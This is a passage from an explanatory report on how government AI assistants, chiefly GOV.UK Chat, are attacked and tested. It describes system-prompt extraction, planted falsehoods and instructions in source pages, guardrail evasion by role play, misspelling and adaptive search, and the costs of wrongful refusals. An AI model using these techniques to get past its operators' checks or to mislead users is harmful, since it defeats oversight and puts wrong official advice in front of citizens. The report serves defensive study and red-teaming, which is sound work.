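GOV.UK also covers so many subjects that off-topic questions are hard to define. A ban on the word "football" would block predictions, but it would also block questions about football banning orders, which courts use to keep violent fans away from matches. GDS has ruled out fixes aimed at particular queries, because an improvement has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages.

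### Extracting the system prompt

Some attackers try to extract the operator's instructions, known as the system prompt. They may ask the assistant to repeat, translate or summarise the text it has received, or ask many small questions and piece the instructions together from the replies. The model can copy the system prompt because it is part of the model's input. An instruction to keep it secret is part of the same input and is no more binding than the rest.

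Government rules call for new source code to be open, but when GDS published most of the code for GOV.UK Chat in January 2025, it withheld the prompts. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) gives two reasons. Tests had shown that the prompts would give a malicious person "a significant advantage" in making the system misbehave. The prompts also contained examples of inflammatory language that the assistant must not produce, which could embarrass GDS if somebody published them out of context.

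The private material came to about 80 kilobytes, or roughly 13,000 words if it were all ordinary English. The team moved it to a separate private store and removed references to it from the history of the public code. Otherwise, an attacker could have found old copies without asking the assistant anything.

GDS's developer page gives attempts to expose the underlying prompts as an example of what a check on a user's question might look for. Such a check is likely to catch a direct request for the prompts, but is less likely to catch a series of ordinary-looking questions about what the assistant can and can't discuss, since genuine users ask those too.

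Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* shows "hidden context exposure" eighth on the 2026 list. That low rank makes sense for an assistant whose prompt contains only rules, because an attacker who reads the rules still has to find a way around them. Operators can limit the harm by never putting passwords or private data in a prompt. They should also assume that the rules will leak eventually, and give testers a copy of the rules to use when attacking the assistant.

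### Planted text in the source pages

An attacker who plants text in a source page harms other users who ask ordinary questions. The text may be an instruction, like the one about soup recipes on the allotments page, or a falsehood, such as a wrong tax deadline. A falsehood works without confusing the model, because the operator has told the model to base its answers on the pages.

Most published work on indirect injection concerns assistants that can do more than answer questions. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, for example, describes an email that tries to make an assistant send its user's passport number to the attacker. GOV.UK Chat cannot send email, so the likely harm is a false or offensive answer, or directions to a fraudulent website.

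The attacker first has to get the text onto a page in the index. On GOV.UK that normally means taking over an official's publishing account or getting an official to publish outside text, perhaps as a quotation in a report on a public consultation. It would be much easier if an assistant indexed pages with public comments, such as GDS's blog posts. America.gov draws on many separate government websites, so its operators have far more publishing systems to worry about.

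GDS's filter on source pages is a weak defence against this attack because it selects pages by their metadata, the descriptive labels attached to each page. A hostile sentence in an approved type of document doesn't change the labels, so the page stays in the index. Edits reach the index automatically, so a malicious edit spreads quickly, but so does the correction once somebody notices the problem.

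Checking the user's question doesn't help, because the question is harmless. The check on the draft answer may catch an insult or personal data that came from a planted instruction, but a false deadline in polite official language breaks no rule about tone or politics. Comparing the answer with its source wouldn't expose the error either, because the source contains the same false date.

The link to the source helps users notice when the assistant has misreported an accurate page. But if an attacker has altered the page itself, users who follow the link will find the same false statement on an official website.

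Links also help only if users have a reason to follow them. An incomplete answer, like the one Which? received about rental income, gives them no reason to, so an attacker could mislead people more by leaving something out than by telling an obvious lie.

An attacker can also target the search by wording a page so that it comes up for many unrelated questions. OWASP includes this kind of problem under "vector and embedding weaknesses", ninth on its list. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* links the latest revision partly to the wider use of retrieval-augmented generation.

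### Running up the bill or blocking the service

Flooding an assistant with questions works even if the model does exactly what its operator intended. GOV.UK Chat can use a language model four times for one question, to check for a jailbreak, choose a route, write the answer and check that answer. Operators generally pay for hosted models by the amount of text processed, so an attacker can raise the bill by sending many questions or very long ones. If the service reaches the limit of its budget or capacity, genuine users wait longer or get no answer.

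Ordinary software can provide most of the defence. GOV.UK Chat limits the number of characters in a question, according to the Government Digital Service's account of the app's design. This caps the cost of each question and incidentally rules out jailbreaks that depend on very long messages. Limiting how often each person can ask questions would deal with repeated attempts.

*Rate Limiting*, by the GOV.UK website's developers, describes limits of this kind. Some pages with forms accept six requests a minute from each internet address. Each server that enforces this limit keeps its own count, so someone whose requests happen to spread across all the servers can send several times as many. GOV.UK's contact form has a shared count and allows only one request a minute from each internet or email address. These limits apply to the website, and GOV.UK Chat's may be different.

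An attacker can get around a limit on requests from each IP address by using many addresses. Tightening the limit can hurt genuine users, since everyone in an office or library may share one address. An assistant that requires people to sign in, as GOV.UK Chat does, can limit requests by account instead, so an attacker needs many accounts.

The Government Digital Service reports that its system coped comfortably with demand in the pilots. That says little about how it would handle a deliberate flood of questions, because the app pilot averaged only about 95 a day. OWASP calls this risk "unbounded consumption" and ranks it sixth.

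Attackers can also use the guardrails to block the service. If text they plant in a popular page makes the assistant write something forbidden, the check on the draft will reject the answer each time, and everyone who asks about that subject will get a refusal.

### Layers that fail together

GDS relies on several defences because each one misses some attacks. The defences use different checkers, which affects how likely they are to miss the same attacks.

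| Defence in GOV.UK Chat | What it examines | What does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching for personal data | The question | Ordinary code |
| Jailbreak check | The question | A language model |
| Question router | The question | A language model |
| Page filter | Labels on the source pages | Ordinary code |
| Numbered checks | The draft answer | A language model |
| Links to sources | The answer and the guidance behind it | The user |

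The pattern matching is the simplest of these, and the wording of a question can't change its rule. It runs before the system saves the question, so an email address that it matches doesn't reach the stored logs. However, it misses anything without a regular format, such as a telephone number spelled out in words. When the Government Digital Service launched the assistant, it claimed that the system "filters out any personal information", which pattern matching can't do.

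A language model can recognise the spelled-out number, but it has the same weakness as the model it guards. It has to read a question to judge whether it is a jailbreak, so the attacker can include text meant to influence the verdict. Two models with similar training may also miss the same disguise. The Government Digital Service's record from October 2025 listed a single large language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for routing questions, writing answers and checking them.

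Suppose, for illustration, that the jailbreak check and the check on the draft each miss 5% of attacks. Out of 10,000 attacks, 500 get past the jailbreak check. If the check on the draft misses 5% of those 500, only 25 reach the user, which is 0.25% of all attacks (5% × 5%).

It holds only if the two checks fail independently, meaning that an attack which beats one is no more likely than any other to beat the second. But the 500 attacks are not a random sample. They are the ones with a disguise good enough to get past a language model, and the next check uses a language model too. If it misses half of them, 250 attacks succeed, ten times as many as the multiplication predicted. If it misses them all, 500 succeed and the second check has added nothing. The correct calculation is:

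share that beats both checks = share that beats the first × share *of those* that beats the second

The checks could also stop more attacks together than they would if their failures were independent. In the example of the play about the minister, the fictional setting hides the purpose of the question, but the insult is plain in the draft, so a check on the draft would be especially good at catching attacks of that sort. GDS's account of the pilots doesn't break down the 508 blocked jailbreak attempts by the layer that stopped them, so nobody outside GDS can tell which case is closer to the truth.

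The numbered rules may also fail together. The developers considered checking each rule with a separate model call, but chose a single call for all of them because it was cheaper and faster. *Output guardrails* acknowledges that a long, complicated prompt is more likely to fail. A draft that confuses the model about one rule may get past the others too.

Using models from different companies, or backing them up with ordinary code, should make shared failures less common but won't eliminate them, since some jailbreaks work on more than one company's model.

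### Attackers who adapt

A failure rate of 5% also holds only if the attacks stay the same. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence, revises the attack and tries again until something works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

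The researchers' automated methods all follow the same loop. A program proposes attacks, scores how close each comes to succeeding, and uses the best ones to produce the next batch. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand. The table gives the automated results.

| How the defence works | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
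| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden test that the attacker should not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

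Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. Prompt Sandwiching is a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on the user's task. A standard set of fixed attacks beat defences of this kind as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search beat them more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a step that had to be completed before the user's, so repeating the user's request didn't stop it.

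The detectors are the defences most similar to GOV.UK Chat's jailbreak check, though most are much smaller models. Many of the attacks that got past them contained nothing obviously hostile. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a detector could not flag such text without also rejecting many more innocent messages. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem. On a selection of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and at least one human attacker succeeded every time.

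These results don't mean that 90% of attacks on a government assistant would succeed. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how much computing power that would take. When they searched for attacks that would get past the detectors, they also saw the detector's confidence score after each try, while a user of GOV.UK Chat sees only an answer or a refusal. Many of the prompt injection tests involved assistants that could take actions, such as deleting files. The success rates aren't comparable between defences, because the researchers followed each defence's own test procedure. None of the 12 defences was a complete government service with several layers of protection and staff monitoring it.

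Even a refusal can give an attacker information about the system's checks. GOV.UK Chat told the Which? writer that its draft answer had not met the content guidelines, which revealed that the question had passed the earlier checks. The 2024 design let the developers either name the rule that a draft had broken or show the same general message for every rule. They chose the general message, which gives an attacker less information but also gives an honest user less help in rewording a question.

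The 508 attempts that GOV.UK Chat blocked are consistent with this research. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and most attempts in a public pilot were probably of that kind. The pilots do not show how well the assistant would resist someone who spent a week attacking it. AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Indian Express.

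Ian Murray, then the British minister for digital government, told The Times that GOV.UK Chat had been "tested to essentially destruction", according to Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*. The engineers at the Government Digital Service were more cautious, writing that no application of this kind is completely foolproof, and the research supports them.

An adaptive attacker usually fails many times before succeeding, so defenders may be able to catch the attack early by spotting the failures. David C recommends logging enough of the model's input and output to do this. GDS monitors GOV.UK Chat continuously and flags possible safety problems for a person to review. Keeping conversations separate from sign-in identities protects privacy, but it may also make it harder to see that many failed attempts came from one person.

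### What the defences cost honest users

GDS could block more attacks by making its checks stricter, but it would also refuse more genuine questions. Because attacks are rare, even a small error rate would affect many genuine questions compared with the number of attacks. In the pilots, about 1.9% of questions were jailbreak attempts, so 10,000 questions would include about 190 attempts and 9,810 genuine questions. Wrongly refusing 1% of the genuine questions would turn away about 98, and wrongly refusing 5% would turn away about 490, more than twice the number of attacks.

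The Government Digital Service (GDS) has not published how often its assistant wrongly refuses questions. It reports that the assistant answers 88% of the questions within its scope, so about one in eight goes unanswered. Guardrails account for only some of these. In the web pilot, people sometimes worded questions in ways the assistant couldn't answer confidently, so GDS had it ask them to clarify.

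Developers have to decide whether it is worse to refuse a legitimate question or to give an unsuitable answer. In 2024 the GOV.UK Chat team planned to give particular attention to wrongful refusals. It accepted that some unsuitable answers would get through, because the first users would be in a closed pilot. Both errors do more harm after a public launch. A person who can't get an answer about a benefit may give up or phone, and the assistant is largely meant to save people from having to call.

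Checks also take time. GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer in the pilots. GDS attributes this to its choice of slower, more accurate models and hasn't published how much of the delay comes from the guardrails. The check on the draft must add some delay, because it can't finish until the draft is complete. GDS asked 144 people to try answers at four different speeds, and they were more satisfied with faster ones.

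Commercial chatbots make the wait feel shorter by streaming, which means showing the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. This conflicts with checking the whole answer before the user sees any of it. If the model writes three harmless sentences and then a forbidden one, the user may read the forbidden sentence before the check rejects it, and may keep a screenshot even if the chatbot then deletes it.

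An operator could hold back each paragraph briefly and check it on its own. This would require more calls to the model, and some faults show only in the complete answer, such as a general rule in the first paragraph whose exception never appears. GDS found that users liked streaming, but it would have to redesign some of its guardrails first, and in March 2026 it was still considering it.

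## How do testers attack an assistant before release?

A public body can find out how well its assistant resists attack by having people attack it before release, a practice known as red teaming. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, studied how companies do this by interviewing experts, talking to firms with red-teaming experience and joining some real exercises. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) describes four stages: planning the exercise, running the attacks, analysing the results and acting on them.

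Ofcom wrote for companies such as social media platforms and meant the paper as a basis for discussion, not as formal guidance. A government assistant can cause different harms, but the same procedure applies. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adds technical detail and covers whole applications, not just the language models inside them.

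An agency can't rely only on the model supplier's tests, because the parts the agency adds also affect safety. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which adding retrieval made some models less safe, and other research in which small changes to the system prompt weakened safety. Most of that team works at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

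### Planning the exercise

The team first defines the harms it is looking for, precisely enough that two people reading the same answer would agree on whether it failed. GovTech chose three groups of harm for public-sector chatbots. Undesirable content, such as hate speech, can upset users and damage the agency's reputation. Specialised advice on law, money or medicine can hurt people who act on it, particularly as they may trust a government chatbot more than they should. Political content can make the civil service look partisan.

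A tax assistant might have a rule that it can explain the law but never recommend a course of action. Ofcom suggests collecting examples that follow such a rule and examples that break it. The earlier drafts about registering for a UTR and forming a company would be one such pair.

The team also sets a pass mark, meaning the worst result it will accept. IMDA recommends setting it before the test, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results. The team can revise the mark afterwards if it has a good reason, such as a new safeguard elsewhere in the service. For illegal content and topics such as self-harm, IMDA recommends accepting no failures on the prompts in the test set.

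Testers then need a defined level of access. In black-box testing, they see only their own questions and the assistant's replies, as an ordinary user would. This shows what a member of the public could achieve in the same time. Alternatively, the developers can give them the system prompt and the guardrail design, to simulate an attacker who has probed the assistant for months or found a leaked copy of the rules. Such knowledge can help an attacker a good deal, as Nasr and colleagues found with one of the defences they tested.

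The assistant should also stay the same during the test, because otherwise nobody can be sure which version the results describe. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), an account of tests on the public chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport, lists platform upgrades during testing among the difficulties.

### Choosing the testers

Colleagues from elsewhere in government are the easiest testers to find, and they can try a prototype that outsiders may not see. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that staff from several departments tested the first version of GOV.UK Chat in 2023. Lead data scientist Matthew Gregory told a reader in the comments that the model had proved "quite robust", but that testers had found some exploits, which the team then guarded against. However, colleagues probably share some of the developers' assumptions,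 and they may phrase questions in official language that the public doesn't use.

Subject experts notice answers that sound right but aren't. A tax officer would see that a reply about rental income had left out the rules on mortgage interest, whereas a security specialist might approve it as polite, relevant and harmless. Tax officers also know which details a fraudster needs to make a false claim, so they can suggest what other testers should try to get the assistant to reveal.

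Security specialists know the attack techniques and can build tools that try thousands of them, but they don't have to be experts in AI. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, paid outside hackers for each fault they found in its AI features. Ofcom reports that one of Snap's safety staff was surprised that many of the hackers knew little about AI and still got past the filters through "creativity and persistence".

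Outside evaluators bring attacks that have worked on other systems, and they have less reason to want the product to pass. Changi Airport used the company Prism Eval, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) used the AI Security Institute (AISI). An outside evaluator may still need a tax officer's help to tell a correct tax answer from one that only sounds right.

The languages testers use also affect what they find. When the firm Vulcan tested a manufacturer's internal chatbot, the guardrails could pass in English but failed in Chinese, according to IMDA. India's Kar Saathi takes questions in Hindi and English, so a team that attacked it only in English would learn little about how it behaves in Hindi.

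### Running the attacks

Ofcom describes three common kinds of scenario. Testers can ask innocent questions and see whether anything goes wrong. They can play a particular attacker, such as a fraudster. They can also try to get past the filters, for example by misspelling words a filter might look for.

A human tester can build on an attack that works. If a request framed as a story gets a forbidden answer, the tester can try more stories. But the work is slow. The AI company Anthropic took eight months to collect nearly 40,000 attacks from 324 paid workers, according to Ofcom.

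Software can produce attacks much faster than people can. In the simplest method, the team writes a set of plain requests and a program rewrites each one in several standard ways to disguise it. Goh and colleagues began with 1,600 basic prompts and used attack templates to turn them into 33,600 harder ones, or 21 for each original. For a tax assistant, the basic prompt might ask for a football prediction, and the templates might recast it as role play or scramble the spelling.

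Unlike fixed sets such as this one, adaptive tools like those of Nasr and colleagues can react to the assistant's replies. Prism Eval used such a tool on the Changi chatbot, which answers questions about check-in, transit and shopping. The tool drew on a large library of known attacks and targeted six kinds of bad behaviour, including misinformation, hate speech and help with illegal activities.

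Testing for indirect prompt injection requires a different set-up because the attack is in a page, not in the question. IMDA recommends listing every outside source the assistant reads, planting a few harmless-looking documents with hidden instructions in those sources, and asking ordinary questions that should lead the assistant to retrieve them. With the allotments page from earlier, testers would ask about allotments and see whether a soup recipe appeared in the answer. They would be wise to use a private copy of the search index, since a page planted in the live index could reach the public.

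Testers can check for leaks by putting a canary phrase, a made-up string of words that appears nowhere else, into a document that the assistant must not reveal. If a simple text search finds the phrase in an answer, that proves the assistant has leaked the document.

### Judging the answers

Ofcom suggests calculating an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result, and breaking it down by harm and by technique. If 50 of 10,000 attacks succeed, the overall rate is 0.5%. But if all 50 came from the 1,000 attacks that used role play, the rate for role play is 5%, and the team knows where to start its repairs.

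A simple count of safe and unsafe answers can hide near misses. The safety company ActiveFence has used a five-point scale that distinguishes between clear refusals, irrelevant replies, and replies that show the model did not recognise the request. All three are harmless during the test, but a model that fails to recognise a dangerous request may comply once it becomes more capable.

People and software both make mistakes when they judge an assistant's answers. One person told Ofcom that reviewers often reach saturation after 20 hours of reading outputs. In a separate study, Ofcom found that one popular hate speech detection tool misidentified 87% of the real hate speech in a test set.

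Teams increasingly use another language model to judge the assistant's replies. Goh and colleagues found this the most effective way to recognise refusals across two quite different chatbots, but they advise checking any automatic judge against human decisions. General-purpose safety classifiers detect obviously harmful text, but a government chatbot can fail without producing any. For example, a kind and sensible reply to a question about self-harm would count as a failure if the agency wanted its assistant to refuse such questions.

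An assistant can also get a perfect score by refusing everything. IMDA therefore recommends adding a set of legitimate questions to the test and counting how many the assistant wrongly refuses. For a tax assistant, these should include innocent questions that look suspicious, such as a question about how tax fraud works from someone who has received a strange letter.

### Repairing and retesting

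Once the team has a list of successful attacks, it tests parts of the system separately to find the cause. For instance, it can run the same attacks with and without the system prompt to see whether the operator's instructions help. To check a guardrail, the team collects the attacks that got through and the legitimate questions that were blocked. Some guardrails give each question a suspicion score and block anything above a cut-off. If a missed attack scored just below the cut-off, lowering the cut-off may be enough, though this would also block more legitimate questions. If the attack scored very low, the guardrail needs a new way to detect that kind of attack.

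The check on GOV.UK Chat's draft answers began as a repair of this kind.

IMDA advises repeating the whole test after a change to the system prompt, because repairing one fault can cause another. The retest should include new attacks, since a repair may stop only the exact wording that testers used. A developer's announcement of a repair is weak evidence that it works. Ofcom reports that researchers at NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, found in 2023 that two leading chatbots produced as many false stories as before, five months after their makers had reportedly strengthened the safeguards.

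Teams sometimes choose to leave a fault unfixed. An expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on a fault that appears only after a long exchange, say more than 20 messages, because ordinary users don't behave that way. That is reasonable if the concern is accidental harm, but someone who wants an embarrassing screenshot of a government assistant may be willing to send that many. Ofcom also advises firms to be prepared to cancel a release if no safeguard would protect users well enough.

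Ofcom estimated that it would take 143 person-days for a hypothetical team of twelve to test a chatbot with 10,000 prompts for one harm, content that promotes eating disorders: 43 for planning, 55 for running the attacks, 30 for analysis and 15 for the report. The attacks take less than two-fifths of that time, and the estimate excludes computing costs and repairs. An agency that tested for several harms would need more time, although Ofcom expects costs to fall with experience.

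### Why a release needs three kinds of test

Red teaming tests for deliberate misuse, but an assistant can also fail in other ways. An accuracy evaluation measures how well the assistant answers ordinary questions. In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into the software and computers around the model.

| Test | What the testers do | A fault it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Try to make the assistant break its rules | A role-play request gets personal tax advice |
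| Accuracy evaluation | Ask ordinary questions and compare the answers with official guidance | A reply about rental income omits mortgage interest |
| Penetration test | Try to break into the surrounding systems | An outsider can read stored conversations |

A good score on one kind of test can give officials false confidence. An assistant may resist every jailbreak but give a landlord the wrong deadline, or answer every tax question correctly but insult a minister when a user asks it to write a play.

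The systems around the assistant need separate testing because an attacker may target them without ever asking the assistant a question. The Government Digital Service says GOV.UK Chat's staff review stored questions and answers on a separate administration site. A flaw in that site could expose the conversations even if the model behaved well. IMDA calls tests with hostile prompts "necessary but insufficient" for cyber security and recommends penetration testing alongside them.

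In practice, the tests overlap. GOV.UK Chat went through an IT Health Check, a security test for British government systems, and GDS arranged for it to include jailbreak attempts.

### From prototype to public release at GOV.UK

GDS used all three tests on GOV.UK Chat over almost three years, and it tried the assistant with limited groups before opening it to every user of the app. This approach, called staged release, limits how many people encounter a fault the developers missed.

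| Stage | Date | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal phases | From July 2023 | GDS staff and colleagues across government |
| First trial with users | 2023 | A dozen people |
| Private pilot | 2023 | 1,000 people by invitation |
| Web pilot | From November 2024 | 10,136 people |
| App pilot | Four weeks in late 2025 | 641 people |
| Quiet release | 26 March 2026 | Any user of the GOV.UK app who opted in |
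| Announced launch | 14 May 2026 | The same, now with publicity |

The 2023 prototype used an OpenAI model. GDS planned five phases of about two weeks each and reviewed the results of each before starting the next. The cross-government red teaming took place in the first three phases, so it ended before any member of the public saw the system.

In the private pilot, nearly 70% of the 157 people who answered a survey found the responses useful, but experts who checked a sample of answers concluded that they were not accurate enough for GOV.UK. In a few cases the system made things up, mostly when a question was ambiguous or inappropriate. GDS also found that some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

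Before the web pilot in November 2024, GDS strengthened the guardrails in response to earlier tests. It also worked with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence and with AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, to keep up with common attacks. At the time, the assistant's welcome message offered help only with business and trade.

GDS ran the app pilot a year later and planned to withdraw access after four weeks. It distributed the test version through TestFlight, Apple's system for trying out unfinished apps, so every participant used an Apple device.

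In March 2026, the Government Digital Service (GDS) opened the assistant to every user of the app without announcing it. GDS says this let it watch people use the service in real conditions and make sure that the safety measures worked as planned. By the official launch seven weeks later, GDS was seeing the same level of performance as in the pilot. The unannounced period tested ordinary use better than it tested attacks, because most pranksters and journalists had no reason yet to look for the assistant.

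### How GDS scored accuracy

The Government Digital Service reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics by March 2026. It credits its own data scientists and better models from the suppliers, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards GDS applies to published content, so a correct but incomplete answer could fail.

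The automated tools used a language model as the judge and scored several qualities separately. Two of them were factual precision and factual recall. IMDA, which also calls recall "completeness", defines them like this:

precision = correct claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer

completeness = correct claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the ideal answer

The reply that Which? received about rental income shows why a tester needs to measure both precision and completeness. It correctly gave the £1,000 allowance and the deadline for registering. Suppose a tax officer's ideal answer also covered the choice between the allowance and actual expenses, the treatment of mortgage interest, and the new digital reporting rules. Both claims in the reply would be correct, a precision of 100%, but the reply would include only two of the five claims the landlord needed, a completeness of 40%.

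GDS reviewed 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand in the web pilot and the answers to 1,338 questions in the app pilot, but it hasn't explained which answers it used to calculate the 76% and 90% figures. If the two figures come from different sets of questions, some of the improvement could be due to easier questions. But the wider range of topics could have made the later test harder.

The 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions that the assistant answered. The assistant answers 88% of the questions within its scope, so if 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79 of every 100 such questions get an accurate answer (88% × 90%).

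The score also depends on the guidance on GOV.UK, which GDS treats as the truth. The tax publisher Ross Martin points out that the assistant does not draw on HMRC's manuals, which set out the tax authority's detailed view of the law, and expects the assistant to be of little use beyond basic tax questions. An answer could match the guidance completely and still miss an exception that a tax officer would know from the manuals.

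### What GDS did not publish

AISI and the IT Health Check both found GOV.UK Chat resilient overall but could not guarantee that every jailbreak would fail. GDS finished the Health Check in September 2025, six months before the quiet release. GDS reports that AISI carried out safety checks before release, but it has not said when or which version AISI tested. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the testers attacked the version the public received.

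GDS also has not published the attacks, the number of attempts, the share that succeeded or the score the assistant had to reach. "Resilient" could describe an assistant that fails once in a hundred attacks or once in ten thousand. GDS has a good reason to keep the attacks private, because other people could reuse them, as they could its prompts. That reason is weaker for the success rate and the required score, which would be much less useful to an attacker.

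Engadget's launch report on America.gov covers the site's privacy promises and planned features but does not mention testing, though the site may still have been tested.

### Singapore's shared tests

Singapore has published more of its method. More than 60 government agencies there run over 100 chatbots on one platform, according to GovTech's *Virtual Intelligent Chat Assistant (VICA)*, and four-fifths of the chatbots serve the public. A separate exercise for each of these roughly 80 chatbots would take about 11,400 person-days, at Ofcom's estimate of 143 person-days each, and would cover only one harm. A shared set of tests takes much less work, although it can't fit each service as closely.

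GovTech tried this approach on two public-facing chatbots shortly before their release. Goh and colleagues sent the 1,600 basic prompts and the 33,600 harder ones to each application as a whole, without examining its parts. They report that the tests revealed risks early enough for the developers to deal with them before release. The paper's main text does not name the chatbots or give their scores, so readers cannot use it to check this claim.

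The team said the test was meant to give only a rough idea of how an assistant stands up to simple or common attacks by a reasonably knowledgeable user. They planned to add conversations of several messages, prompts in other languages and automated red teaming later. The test would therefore not have covered a gradual attack like Crescendo.

GovTech has since turned the method into Litmus, a service for other agencies. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* describes Litmus as part of a larger platform that also includes Sentinel, a set of ready-made guardrails. IMDA reports that Litmus has 1,600 prompts and that, by default, an assistant passes if at least 95% of its answers are safe. An assistant could therefore pass with 80 unsafe answers.

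IMDA's explanation is that most users are harmless and that no application can resist every highly creative attack. Agencies can change the threshold, but IMDA expects them to investigate and fix even a single case where an assistant gives harmful specialised advice or could mislead citizens, whatever the overall score.

A separate GovTech project, *Responsible AI Bench*, publishes results for models rather than for assistants in service. One of its tests uses 50 hostile prompts, many in the local English known as Singlish, in four imaginary deployments. A language model classifies each reply as rejecting the request, redirecting it somewhere safe or engaging with it. Models must reject or redirect at least 88% of the prompts to be in the top third, so even those models may engage with roughly one in eight.

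Singapore also brings in people from outside its government. IMDA ran a red-teaming exercise in late 2024 in which experts from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in language models and found it in everyday use as well as under attack. The next round tested applications instead of models, and more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to make the applications leak data, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026).

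Public chatbots remain difficult to compare, even in Singapore. The AI Verify Foundation lists the lack of standard benchmarks among the problems in the Changi Airport tests, so the airport had no agreed scale for judging its chatbot's results.

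## How much testing is enough?

Some jailbreaks might still work on GOV.UK Chat, even though the Government Digital Service (GDS) blocked 508 attempts in its pilots. Ten rolls of a fair die produce no six about one time in six, so ten rolls without a six do not show that the die has none. But a long enough run of failed attacks limits how high the success rate can plausibly be, and an agency can calculate that limit in advance to decide how many attacks to run.

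### What a clean record proves

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that no attempt affects another. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. If p were 5%, a run of 508 failures would be almost impossible, so a clean record rules out a rate that high. If p were 0.01%, the same run would occur about 95% of the time, so a clean record can't rule that out. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate for which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

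(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value of p is the 95% upper bound on the success rate, about 0.59% for 508 attempts. The approximation 3/n also gives 0.59%, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If many agencies calculated a bound this way, the true rate would be at or below the bound in at least 95% of cases. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that GOV.UK Chat's true rate is under 0.59%, since that chance would also depend on what people had reason to believe before the test.

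Even a 0.59% success rate can mean many successful attacks on a busy service. If a tax assistant received a million questions a month and about 1.9% were jailbreak attempts, as in the GDS pilots, it would face roughly 19,160 attempts a month. If 0.59% of them succeeded, the assistant would produce forbidden output about 113 times a month. The real number could also be zero, and 508 failures are too few to tell which is right.

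| Attempts, all failing | 95% upper bound | Successes a month still possible for the tax assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 566 |
| 508 | 0.59% | 113 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 19 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 6 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 2 |

Cutting the bound to a tenth takes ten times as many attempts. Ofcom's estimate of 143 person-days was for 10,000 prompts aimed at a single harm. An agency that wanted a bound below 0.01% would need about three times as many prompts for each harm. The agency decides how low the bound should be.

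These numbers also apply only if every attempt fails. A single success in 508 attempts raises the bound to about 0.93%. If the developers then repair the fault, they can't simply add new failed attempts to the old ones, because the earlier attempts tested a different version of the assistant.

### Why the true rate may be higher

The 508 attempts came from people who had joined a pilot, and probably few of them were skilled attackers, but the formula treats the attempts as a random sample of all the attacks the assistant will ever face. Suppose one attempt in a hundred comes from an expert who succeeds 20% of the time, and everyone else always fails. The overall success rate is then 0.2%, and the assistant would still have about a 36% chance of stopping all 508 attempts. If the pilot attracted no experts, the assistant would be certain to stop them all.

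Attempts by the same person also tend to resemble one another. If about 50 people made ten attempts each, and each of them kept repeating one trick, then GDS saw only about 50 different tricks. The upper bound for 50 attempts is 5.8%, ten times as high. Survey statisticians deal with intermediate cases by calculating an effective number of attempts:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of attempts per person, and r measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If each person makes ten attempts and r is 0.5, the 508 attempts give about as much information as 92 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 3.2%.

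Automated tests have this problem too. GovTech's 33,600 harder prompts were variations on 1,600 basic ones. If none of them got past the assistant's safeguards, a tester who counted them as independent would report an upper bound of about 0.009% on the attack success rate. Counting only the 1,600 originals would give about 0.19%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, since the way a request is disguised can affect the result more than the request itself.

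A more serious problem with the pilot figures is that they omit attempts nobody noticed, and successful attacks may be the hardest to notice. GDS has not explained how it identified the 508 attempts. If it counted only the questions that its jailbreak check stopped, the record would show every attempt as blocked, no matter how many others got through. A planned red-team exercise avoids this problem because the testers know about every attempt they made.

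Attackers can also change their methods after the test. No formula based on past attempts can allow for this, but an experiment can show how large the effect might be.

### From 11% to 81% with new attacks

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI systems, ran such an experiment on AI agents. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) covers agent hijacking, in which indirect prompt injection makes an agent carry out the attacker's task.

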